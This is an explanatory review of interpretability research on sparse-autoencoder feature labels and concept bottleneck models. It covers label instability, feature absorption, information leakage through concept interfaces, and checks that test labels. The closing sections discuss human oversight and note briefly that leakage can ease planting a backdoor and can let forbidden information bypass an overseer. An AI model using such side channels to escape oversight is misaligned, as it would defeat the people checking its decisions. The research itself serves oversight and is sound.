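van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, asked whether a label's score would stay the same if they repeated the procedure with small changes. They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 would mean that each feature kept its score, and they call anything below 0.5 poor. The table gives their results for Pythia-160M, a small open language model.

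| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which passages the procedure happened to draw | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| The collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| The model that wrote the labels | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| The wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

A feature may score differently on program code and on Wikipedia simply because it belongs to one kind of text. The choice of passages from a single collection should hardly matter, but it greatly changed which features scored highest. The average scores stayed fairly steady, but the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as often as chance would produce, so anyone who picks features by their scores would pick different ones from a new draw.

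### Do the scores tell trained networks from random ones?

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that labels for SAE features scored similarly in trained and random networks when the models were larger. This is surprising because a random network has learned nothing, so its features should be harder to name. The team trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random parameters, then labelled 100 features per SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. Scores fell to about chance in a control where each token had a new random code every time it appeared.

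One possible explanation is that a random network still gives the word "lemon" much the same activations each time, so an SAE can find a feature for "lemon" that the label "the word lemon" predicts well. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while features in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range. They argue that a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has learned something from a trained network, though they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from one.

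Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. Averaged over 200 features, the labels of a fully trained SAE scored 0.90, and those of a version whose decoder directions had to stay close to random starting points scored 0.88. But each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room for a good deal of learning. When they froze the directions completely, the SAE accounted for 58% of the variance, against 85% for a trained one. The frozen versions are a reason for caution about the scores, but trained directions were still better at some things.

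### Do two seeds give the same features?

Here too, one run is a poor guide to what another would find. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in their seed. They matched each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, and counted it as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions. The SAEs shared 42% of their features when trained on Pythia-160M with 32,768 features, and 30% when trained on the larger Llama 3 8B with 131,072 features. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no match in any other run.

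Some of the unmatched features had good labels. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a detection score of 0.865. Its nearest match in the other run responded to characters inside longer words.

The result depends on the type and size of the SAE. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training was robust to the choice between two seeds. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the older kind of SAE, which penalises the sum of the feature values, and less with larger SAEs. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers should prioritise consistency, and reports an average similarity of 0.80 between TopK runs with suitable design choices. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports a large improvement from fixing the relation between each feature's encoder and decoder directions.

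Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features each on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing features from the stable group damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many from the unstable group. Labels mentioned parts of words for 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones.

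The unstable features were also less random than they looked. Together, they covered much the same region of the activation space in each run, but the runs divided that region along different axes. This is a smaller-scale version of the rotation problem from the earlier theorem. Sparsity determines most of the axes, but in some regions several sets of axes fit about equally well.

As with VAEs, a mistake that recurs in every run looks stable, and sparsity encourages at least one such mistake.

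### Features that go silent

Sparsity favours the code with the fewest active features, even if a person would choose another. For example, an SAE could represent the word "short" with two features, "starts with S" and "short". Because "short" always starts with S, the SAE could instead add the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and leave the general feature inactive for that word. This rebuilds the activations equally well with one fewer active feature. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*.

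Researchers first produced this effect on purpose, in a small artificial data set where one feature was active in 25% of inputs and a second in 5%. When the two were independent, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovered both. When the second appeared only alongside the first, the SAE instead learned one feature for "first without second" and another for "first and second together". This lowered the average number of active features per input from 0.30 to 0.25.

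They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, using the first letters of words because the right answer is always known. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S" and was a fairly good detector, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect). But it didn't respond to "short", while a feature for that specific word did. Switching off the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When they removed the "starts with S" part of that feature's direction, the effect disappeared. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones.

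The usual naming procedure is unlikely to reveal this, because the labelling model receives passages in which the feature is active, and the exceptions are all passages in which it isn't. A few measurements would have exposed the earlier mixture of position and brightness, but an absorbed feature can be right on nearly every word and fail to activate on a few that nobody thought to try. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, now measures absorption and includes partial cases that the original method missed.

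### Bigger sets of features

An SAE's designer chooses how many features it has, and different choices give different names. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features on GPT-2 by moving features from one SAE into another and checking whether the reconstruction improved.

Some features split as the SAEs grew. In an example from earlier work, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three features, one for its letters, one for its digits and one for encoded text. Other features were new, so the smaller SAEs had missed them altogether. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768.

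Features also merged. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, one for each colour and each shape, and activate two for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, and activate only one at a time. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions of 49,152 features from the first. It broke the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the parts' labels picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the rest may include something specific to Einstein.

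No SAE size gave a complete set of features that couldn't be divided further, so Leask and colleagues advise choosing the size to suit the task. In a VAE with ten dimensions, the question is whether a dimension mixes two factors, but "Einstein" may be a good name for an SAE feature even if that feature is a mixture.

### Are the named features useful?

The best-known evidence for steering is Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and its model kept bringing up the bridge. This shows that amplifying a named feature can change what a model writes in the expected way, but not that features are the best way to steer a model. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* cites a study in which simple baselines steered better than sparse-autoencoder features. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*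 (2026) cites another in which steering improved the targeted safety behaviour but made the model worse at unrelated tasks.

Korznikov and colleagues tested editing more precisely by replacing some feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checking whether the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. Trained SAEs scored about 0.72 to 0.74 at most sparsity levels, and those with completely frozen directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. This is evidence that learned directions help. But the test uses examples to choose which features to swap, so it doesn't depend on their names.

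For detection, SAE features are compared with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled activations. None of the SAEs that Chanin and colleagues tested matched a probe at recognising first letters. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* also cites Kantamneni and colleagues, who found no advantage for SAE features in a similar comparison. Someone who already knows what to look for and has labels is usually better off with a probe. An SAE is more useful for suggesting things to look for, which can then be tested on a few labelled examples.

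In a large set of features, some will seem to match a concept by chance. Suppose someone tests each feature on 100 passages, half of which contain some concept, and no feature does better than guessing. Each feature has about a 0.2% chance of getting at least 65 right. This will almost never happen among ten features, but it will happen about 130 times among 73,728. Korznikov and colleagues make the same point about their own detection test, in which the best single feature from a trained SAE scored 0.72 and the best from a frozen one scored 0.69. Checking the chosen features on new passages filters out those that scored well by luck.

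No such check works for features that the SAE never found. Paulo and Belrose recall the hope that a full list of a model's features would let people verify that the model will never lie. A labelled feature for lying can be tested on examples of lies, but if an SAE lacks one, an SAE trained with another seed or more features might still find it.

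## How far can a human label on a narrow interface be trusted?

One person could check ten feature labels by hand, but not tens of thousands. Suppose one learned module, the encoder, turns a photograph of a lemon into two numbers labelled "distance" and "browning". A second learned module, the reader module, grades the fruit from those numbers alone. If the labels are right, a person can see why a lemon got its grade and correct a mistake by changing a number. If they are wrong, the grades may still be right, but the person's corrections will have unexpected effects.

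### When does a name fit?

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) describes naming as a game called name transfer. A person has a set of knobs, each controlling one concept that the person understands, such as an object's size or colour. The person turns one knob at a time and watches a display of the machine's numbers. If only the "size" knob moves a number, the person can call that number "size".

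Their formal version, which they call alignment, requires each named number *M_j* to have the form

$$M_j=\mu_j\big(G_{\pi(j)},\,N_j\big)$$

Here *G*_π(j) is the one concept matched to number *j*, *N_j* is random noise, and μ_j is the function that links them. There are two conditions:

- **No mixing.** While the matched concept stays fixed, *M_j* doesn't change, even if someone forces the other concepts to new values.
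- **One direction.** Averaged over the noise, *M_j* always rises or always falls as its concept increases.

Marconato and colleagues prove that the no-mixing condition is equivalent to disentanglement, so the one-direction condition makes alignment stricter than disentanglement. Suppose a number responds only to camera distance, but its value is 3 at one metre, 1 at two, 4 at three and 2 at four. The number is disentangled, but someone who raised it from 2 to 3 would be surprised to see the camera jump from four metres to one. The identifiability proofs still allow the dimensions to be reordered and unevenly stretched, but these changes are harmless because the values within each dimension stay in order.

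People label with their own concepts, which may differ from the factors that produced the data. Biological processes make an apple look ripe, but most people think of it as red. Concepts also vary between people. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", which means nothing to most patients. A label that suits one user can therefore mislead another.

The game also tests names in only one direction, because the person changes a concept and watches the numbers. An operator does the reverse, changing a number and watching the output, and a name can pass one test and fail the other. In code B for the four faces, the first bit always matches age, so it meets both conditions for the name "age". But gender depends on whether the two bits match, so a module that reports gender needs both. If an operator set the first bit to 0 to remove age, the module would report every old woman as a man,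 because the second bit responds to age as well as gender. Acting on one number's name is therefore safe only if each of the other numbers also responds to only one concept.

Marconato and colleagues give an example in which two latent dimensions are labelled correctly but can still mislead a user. People expect a piece of metal to change colour as it heats up. If a model has separate dimensions for temperature and colour, raising the value for temperature doesn't change the value for colour.

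### Leakage as a failure of naming

Leakage is information in a number about anything other than what the number is named for. Suppose a network is trained on the synthetic shapes, with every image labeled for shape and size, and learns one number for each. Someone then tries to predict from those two numbers whether an object is nearer the top-right or the bottom-left corner. Shape and size have nothing to do with position, so any accuracy better than guessing must come from leakage.

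Marconato and colleagues measure it by comparing the best predictor *q* that uses the named numbers with the best predictor *r* that ignores them:

$$\Lambda=\max_{q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y\,|\,M)\big]-\max_{r}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log r(y)\big]$$

Marconato and colleagues prove that, when the answer *y* depends only on factors that the numbers *M* should not contain, the leakage Λ is zero if *M* carries no information about those factors. An aligned number depends only on its own concept, so it can't leak. They argue that leakage comes from mixing concepts within a number, not from using continuous numbers for yes/no concepts, as earlier work had claimed.

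The definition uses interventions on the outside factors, which separates leakage from ordinary correlation. If someone painted a banana blue and the latent dimension for shape kept the same value, the label "shape" would still fit, even though shape usually helps to predict colour.

### Why labels in training are not enough

It seems natural to fix the names in advance by training each number to match a human label. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) takes this approach. For example, a model first predicts concepts such as "bone spurs" from an x-ray, then predicts the severity of arthritis from the concepts alone. There are three ways to train the two parts:

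- **Independent:** the encoder learns from the concept labels, and the reader module learns from the true concept values.
- **Sequential:** the encoder learns in the same way, but the reader module learns from the encoder's outputs.
- **Joint:** both learn together, and a weight λ sets how much the concept labels count against the final task.

Two experiments in 2021 showed that the numbers on an interface could carry much more information than their labels described. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) used 36,369 knee x-rays, ten clinical concepts and a standard grade of arthritis severity. It trained models whose interface held only one concept, and compared them with a reader module that received that concept's true value. The table shows the typical error in the predicted grade.

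| Training | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

Removing nine of the ten concepts barely hurt the jointly trained models, which did better with the remaining concept than anyone could by knowing its exact value. Each number was named after one clinical sign but carried much of the encoder's information about severity.

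On photographs of birds, heatmaps for the concept "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and heatmaps for "leg colour" missed the leg. Margeloiu and colleagues concede that heatmaps may be a poor tool for this purpose, so the error figures are stronger evidence.

Margeloiu and colleagues thought that independent training might be the only safe option. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage in sequential training too, even though it also trains the encoder without the final task and so does not reward it for encoding the answer. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained an encoder on two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5". The right answer to both was always "no", so the true labels could not help tell odd digits from even ones. But a reader module trained on the encoder's two probabilities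 did so with 69% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

The encoder's probabilities depend on how much each digit looks like a 4 or a 5. For example, outputs of 0.01 and 0.10 would both mean "no", but 0.10 might be typical of a 9 and 0.01 of a 0. The encoder could get every label right while its outputs still helped to identify the digit.

Mahinpei and colleagues also generated data from three independent yes/no concepts and trained models to predict whether at least two were true. With the true values of only two concepts, the best possible AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) is 0.875. A jointly trained model that represented each of those two concepts as a number reached 0.999, and each number predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. They then added an unlabelled third number to capture the missing concept. It did so in only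 some runs, and it sometimes held information about the labelled concepts. Making the representations uncorrelated did not stop leakage either.

Rounding each output to yes or no greatly reduces how much information it can leak. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding brought accuracy back to about 50% on data where the concepts were uninformative by design. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that even rounded outputs can reveal a lot if there are enough of them.

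Fixing the reader module in advance doesn't guarantee good concepts. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes models that reach high accuracy with low-quality concepts even when given the correct rule for combining them.

### A perfect score with the wrong label

The 20-degree mixture, again only an illustration, shows how accuracy can hide a wrong label. Someone has labelled *z₁* (0.94*a* + 0.34*b*) "a" and *z₂* (−0.34*a* + 0.94*b*) "b", and the reader module's job is to report *b*. Training teaches it to undo the rotation:

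$$\text{output}=0.34\,z_1+0.94\,z_2=b$$

The output is exactly right for every input. An operator now wants to be sure that *a* plays no part in the result, so the operator clamps the number labelled "a", which means holding it at a fixed value, in this case zero. If the labels were right, *b* would come through untouched. Instead,

$$\text{output}=0.94\,z_2=0.88\,b-0.32\,a$$

Before the clamp, the output did not depend on *a* at all. The clamp that was supposed to remove *a* put it in.

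If *a* is an object's horizontal position and *b* its brightness, an object of average brightness two standard deviations to the right would now come out 0.64 standard deviations darker than average. Over all inputs the typical error is about 0.34 standard deviations, but the output still correlates at 0.94 with the true brightness. An operator who looked only at average performance after the clamp could easily conclude that it had worked.

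The perfect score is no evidence that the labels are correct, because a reader module can undo a rotation by any angle. The system would score just as well at 45 degrees, where each number depends equally on *a* and *b*. An engineer might notice the 0.34 in this reader module's formula and ask why a module that reports *b* uses the number labelled "a", but a large neural network has no such formula to look at.

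### The same fault in trained networks

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) found pairs of trained models that had nearly the same accuracy but behaved very differently when someone corrected the concepts. They replaced every number on the interface with its concept's true value and measured how far accuracy fell below that of a reader module trained on true values.

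| Data set | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Shortfall with true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 3D Shapes | λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67 points |
| Synthetic shapes | λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 |
| Synthetic shapes | λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 14 points |
| Artificial table of numbers | Outputs between 0 and 1 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 |
| Artificial table of numbers | Unlimited outputs | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30 points |

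In the second row, the model got every concept and every answer right. But its accuracy collapsed when the correct concept values replaced its own outputs, because the reader module had relied on small differences between outputs that stood for the same value.

Parisini and colleagues propose two scores for detecting this leakage without running the corrections. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) indicates whether a predicted concept *ĉ_i* contains more information about the answer *y* than the true concept *c_i*. Interconcept leakage (ICL) indicates whether two predicted concepts share more information than the true ones.

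$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\Big(0,\;\frac{I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\Big)$$

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij}=\max\big(0,\;S(\hat c_i,\hat c_j)-S(c_i,c_j)\big),\qquad S(u,v)=\frac{I(u;v)}{\sqrt{H(u)\,H(v)}}$$

Here *S* is the information that two quantities share, scaled by their entropies.

Across eight test settings, the correlation with the shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL and from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL. Both scores are useful as warnings, but neither is precise enough to rule out a shortfall in a particular model.

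In the 20-degree example, ICL is zero even though both rotated numbers are mixtures of *a* and *b*. This is because the two numbers are independent, and so are *a* and *b*. CTL detects the mixing because *z₁* carries about 0.09 bits about *b*, while the true *a* carries none. If the task depended only on *a*, CTL would detect nothing in *z₁*.

A score near zero can also mean that the model doesn't use the interface. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both scores for four designs, with one seed each. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 for CTL and 0.012 for ICL, and a probabilistic version had the most leakage, at 0.108 and 0.041. An energy-based version scored 0.002 and 0.000, but only because it predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts.

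Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to four causes: too little weight on the concept labels, outputs that can hold more information than the concept needs, missing concepts, and a reader module too simple for the task. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using too simple a reader module increased it in 7 of 9. Raising the weight on the concept labels reduced leakage but never eliminated it.

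*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) locates the flaw in the training objective, which rewards each number for encoding its concept but never penalises it for encoding anything more. Even in a list of only ten numbers, each can take a huge range of values, so in the worst case a single number could encode the whole image.

To reduce this leakage, Almudévar and colleagues add another penalty. For a yes/no concept, it pulls the number towards 3 if the concept is present and towards −3 if it is absent, while the encoder adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The penalty discourages the encoder from keeping small differences between two "yes" images, and the noise blurs them. The targets also give the operator sensible values to use when correcting a concept. In ordinary models, engineers use the 5th and 95th percentiles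 of the number's observed values as a guess at what the reader module will treat as "no" and "yes". Almudévar and colleagues report more interpretable representations and better-behaved corrections. The penalty needs a concept label for every training image, and it can only protect against leakage into numbers that have labels.

### Five ways to check a label

Someone who has inherited a labelled interface can run several checks. The table shows what each check requires and how it would perform on the 20-degree example.

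| Check | What the tester needs | Result on the 20-degree example |
|---|---|---|
| Vary each true factor alone | Pairs of inputs that differ in one known factor | Caught: raising *a* by 1 moves *z₁* by 0.94 and *z₂* by −0.34 |
| Predict the other factors from each number | True factor values for a sample of inputs | Caught: *z₁* accounts for 12% of the variance of *b* |
| Clamp or swap numbers | Knowledge of which outputs should not change | Caught: the output changes from *b* to 0.88*b* − 0.32*a* |
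| Compare seeds | No labels | Missed if both runs learn the same rotation |
| Break the usual correlations | Unusual combinations of factors, with the correct outputs | Missed: the output is still perfect |

**Varying one factor** puts the name-transfer game into practice. Marconato and colleagues recommend a score that measures how much a latent's value changes when its matched factor is held fixed and the others vary. In the 20-degree example, holding *a* at its average and moving *b* from −2 to 2 moves *z₁* from −0.68 to 0.68, whereas a latent correctly named "a" would not change.

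Someone could test "zoom level" in this way with a camera and a bag of lemons. The number should change steadily across photographs of one lemon taken from several distances, and stay the same across photographs of good and bad lemons taken from the same distance. The tester has to control the scene but doesn't have to measure anything. The check can't reveal a factor that nobody thought to vary, such as the lighting, and some factors are hard to change alone outside a simulation. It also tests only the encoder, so the first bit of code B would pass as "age".

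**Predicting the other factors** from each number can reveal mixtures too faint to see in a traversal. It needs true values for every factor of interest, though a hundred or so images may be enough. The result needs a baseline, because a fruit's true shape already predicts its colour to some extent. Parisini and colleagues criticise an older score of this kind, computed by training small networks to make the predictions, for lacking a reliable zero. It was high even for models that couldn't leak because they passed on only yes or no. Predicting from one number at a time also misses information spread across several. In code B, neither bit alone carries any information about gender, but the two together determine it.

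Clamping a number, or swapping it with the same number from another input, tests the reader module as well as the encoder. Swapping has the advantage of using a value that really occurs. Suppose two objects have average brightness, one a standard deviation to the right of centre and the other a standard deviation to the left. Giving the first object the second's *z₁* changes the reader's brightness output from 0 to −0.64, which shows that the label is wrong.

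The tester doesn't need factor values for this, but has to know that the output shouldn't depend on *a*. If the task did depend on *a*, the output should change, and the tester would need correct answers to judge whether it changed by the right amount. Parisini and colleagues conclude that a fall in accuracy after corrections always indicates leakage, but that a good result doesn't rule it out. A reader module may ignore the mislabelled number, while another module attached to the same interface might use it.

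Training can also make corrections look more effective than they are. Some models represent each concept with two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects one of them. If the model is trained with corrections, it may learn to put more information about the answer into the correct list. Parisini and colleagues found this on two of their five data sets. Accuracy then rises after a correction partly because the correct list contains information about the answer, whatever the concept means.

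**Comparing models trained from different random seeds** needs no labels and catches names that hold only for some seeds. The unlabelled third number in Mahinpei and colleagues' model would fail this test, because it took up the missing concept in only some runs. The comparison misses mistakes that every run makes, as it did with the VAEs whose noise favours the same wrong axes each time.

**Testing on cases that break the usual correlations** reveals when a reader module relies on two things going together, as did the classifier of Funke and colleagues that failed on unsmiling men. The encoder can also fail this way. Marconato and colleagues describe a network that learned shape and size from objects in the centre of the picture, then began to leak information about position when the objects moved towards the edges. Scoring the output doesn't require factor values, but someone has to find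 or make the unusual cases and know the right answers.

This check misses the 20-degree fault because the reader module undoes the rotation for every combination of *a* and *b*. A tester who has the true values of *a* can do better by checking the label directly on the unusual data. The correlation between *z₁* and *a* is 0.99 when *a* and *b* have a correlation of 0.8, which makes the label look almost perfect, but it falls to 0.94 when *a* and *b* are independent.

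### The case for readable interfaces

Parisini and colleagues argue for concept interfaces because these allow human oversight in high-risk settings such as medicine. A doctor can see which concepts led to a recommendation and correct one that is wrong, without relying on an explanation constructed afterwards. They define this benefit narrowly, requiring that the output follow only from the values of meaningful concepts.

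Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. Training may push that information into the number for tumour grade. A doctor who corrected the grade would then also unknowingly change what the model had inferred about the spread. They therefore consider models with such leakage potentially unsafe for critical decisions. They also cite work in which leakage made it easier to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that lets an attacker influence a model's predictions.

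The recommended first step is to train reader modules on the true concept values. If even a complicated reader performs badly, some concepts are missing, and the task doesn't suit this approach without more labels. The interface should also carry no more information than the concepts need, for example only yes or no for a yes/no concept.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, objects that concepts are nearly always missing in practice, so this advice would rule out most real tasks. He defends what he calls benign leakage, where a model keeps the extra information outside the part of the representation that a correction changes. To encourage it, he adds a term to the training loss that measures the model's task error after every concept is set to its true value.

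He tested this on the bird photographs, with only 22 concepts. A model with 22 named numbers and 500 unnamed ones identified the species 73% of the time, compared with 48% for a model without leakage. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well. He also compared their five most heavily weighted inputs for each species, and on average 4.3 of them were the same. Two leak-free models with different seeds shared 4.5. Without the extra training term, the overlap fell to 2.0.

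This is good evidence that a system can use named numbers much as their names suggest while also using other information, if it was trained on corrected values. Mahinpei and colleagues had found that extra capacity alone was not enough. But someone reading the 22 names still can't see what the 500 other numbers contribute. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this and argues that a partial explanation is still useful. He sets aside the worry that such models may rely on misleading correlations, arguing that it applies to all neural networks.

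Much of the disagreement is about what the overseer needs. An overseer who wants accurate predictions and a way to supply expert knowledge can accept an interface with a side channel, as long as tests show that corrections work. An overseer who needs to confirm that a decision did not depend on a patient's sex or the hospital's brand of scanner can't accept a side channel, because the information could travel through the unnamed numbers. This overseer would have to test every number for the forbidden information, alone and in combination, including the numbers whose names sound harmless.
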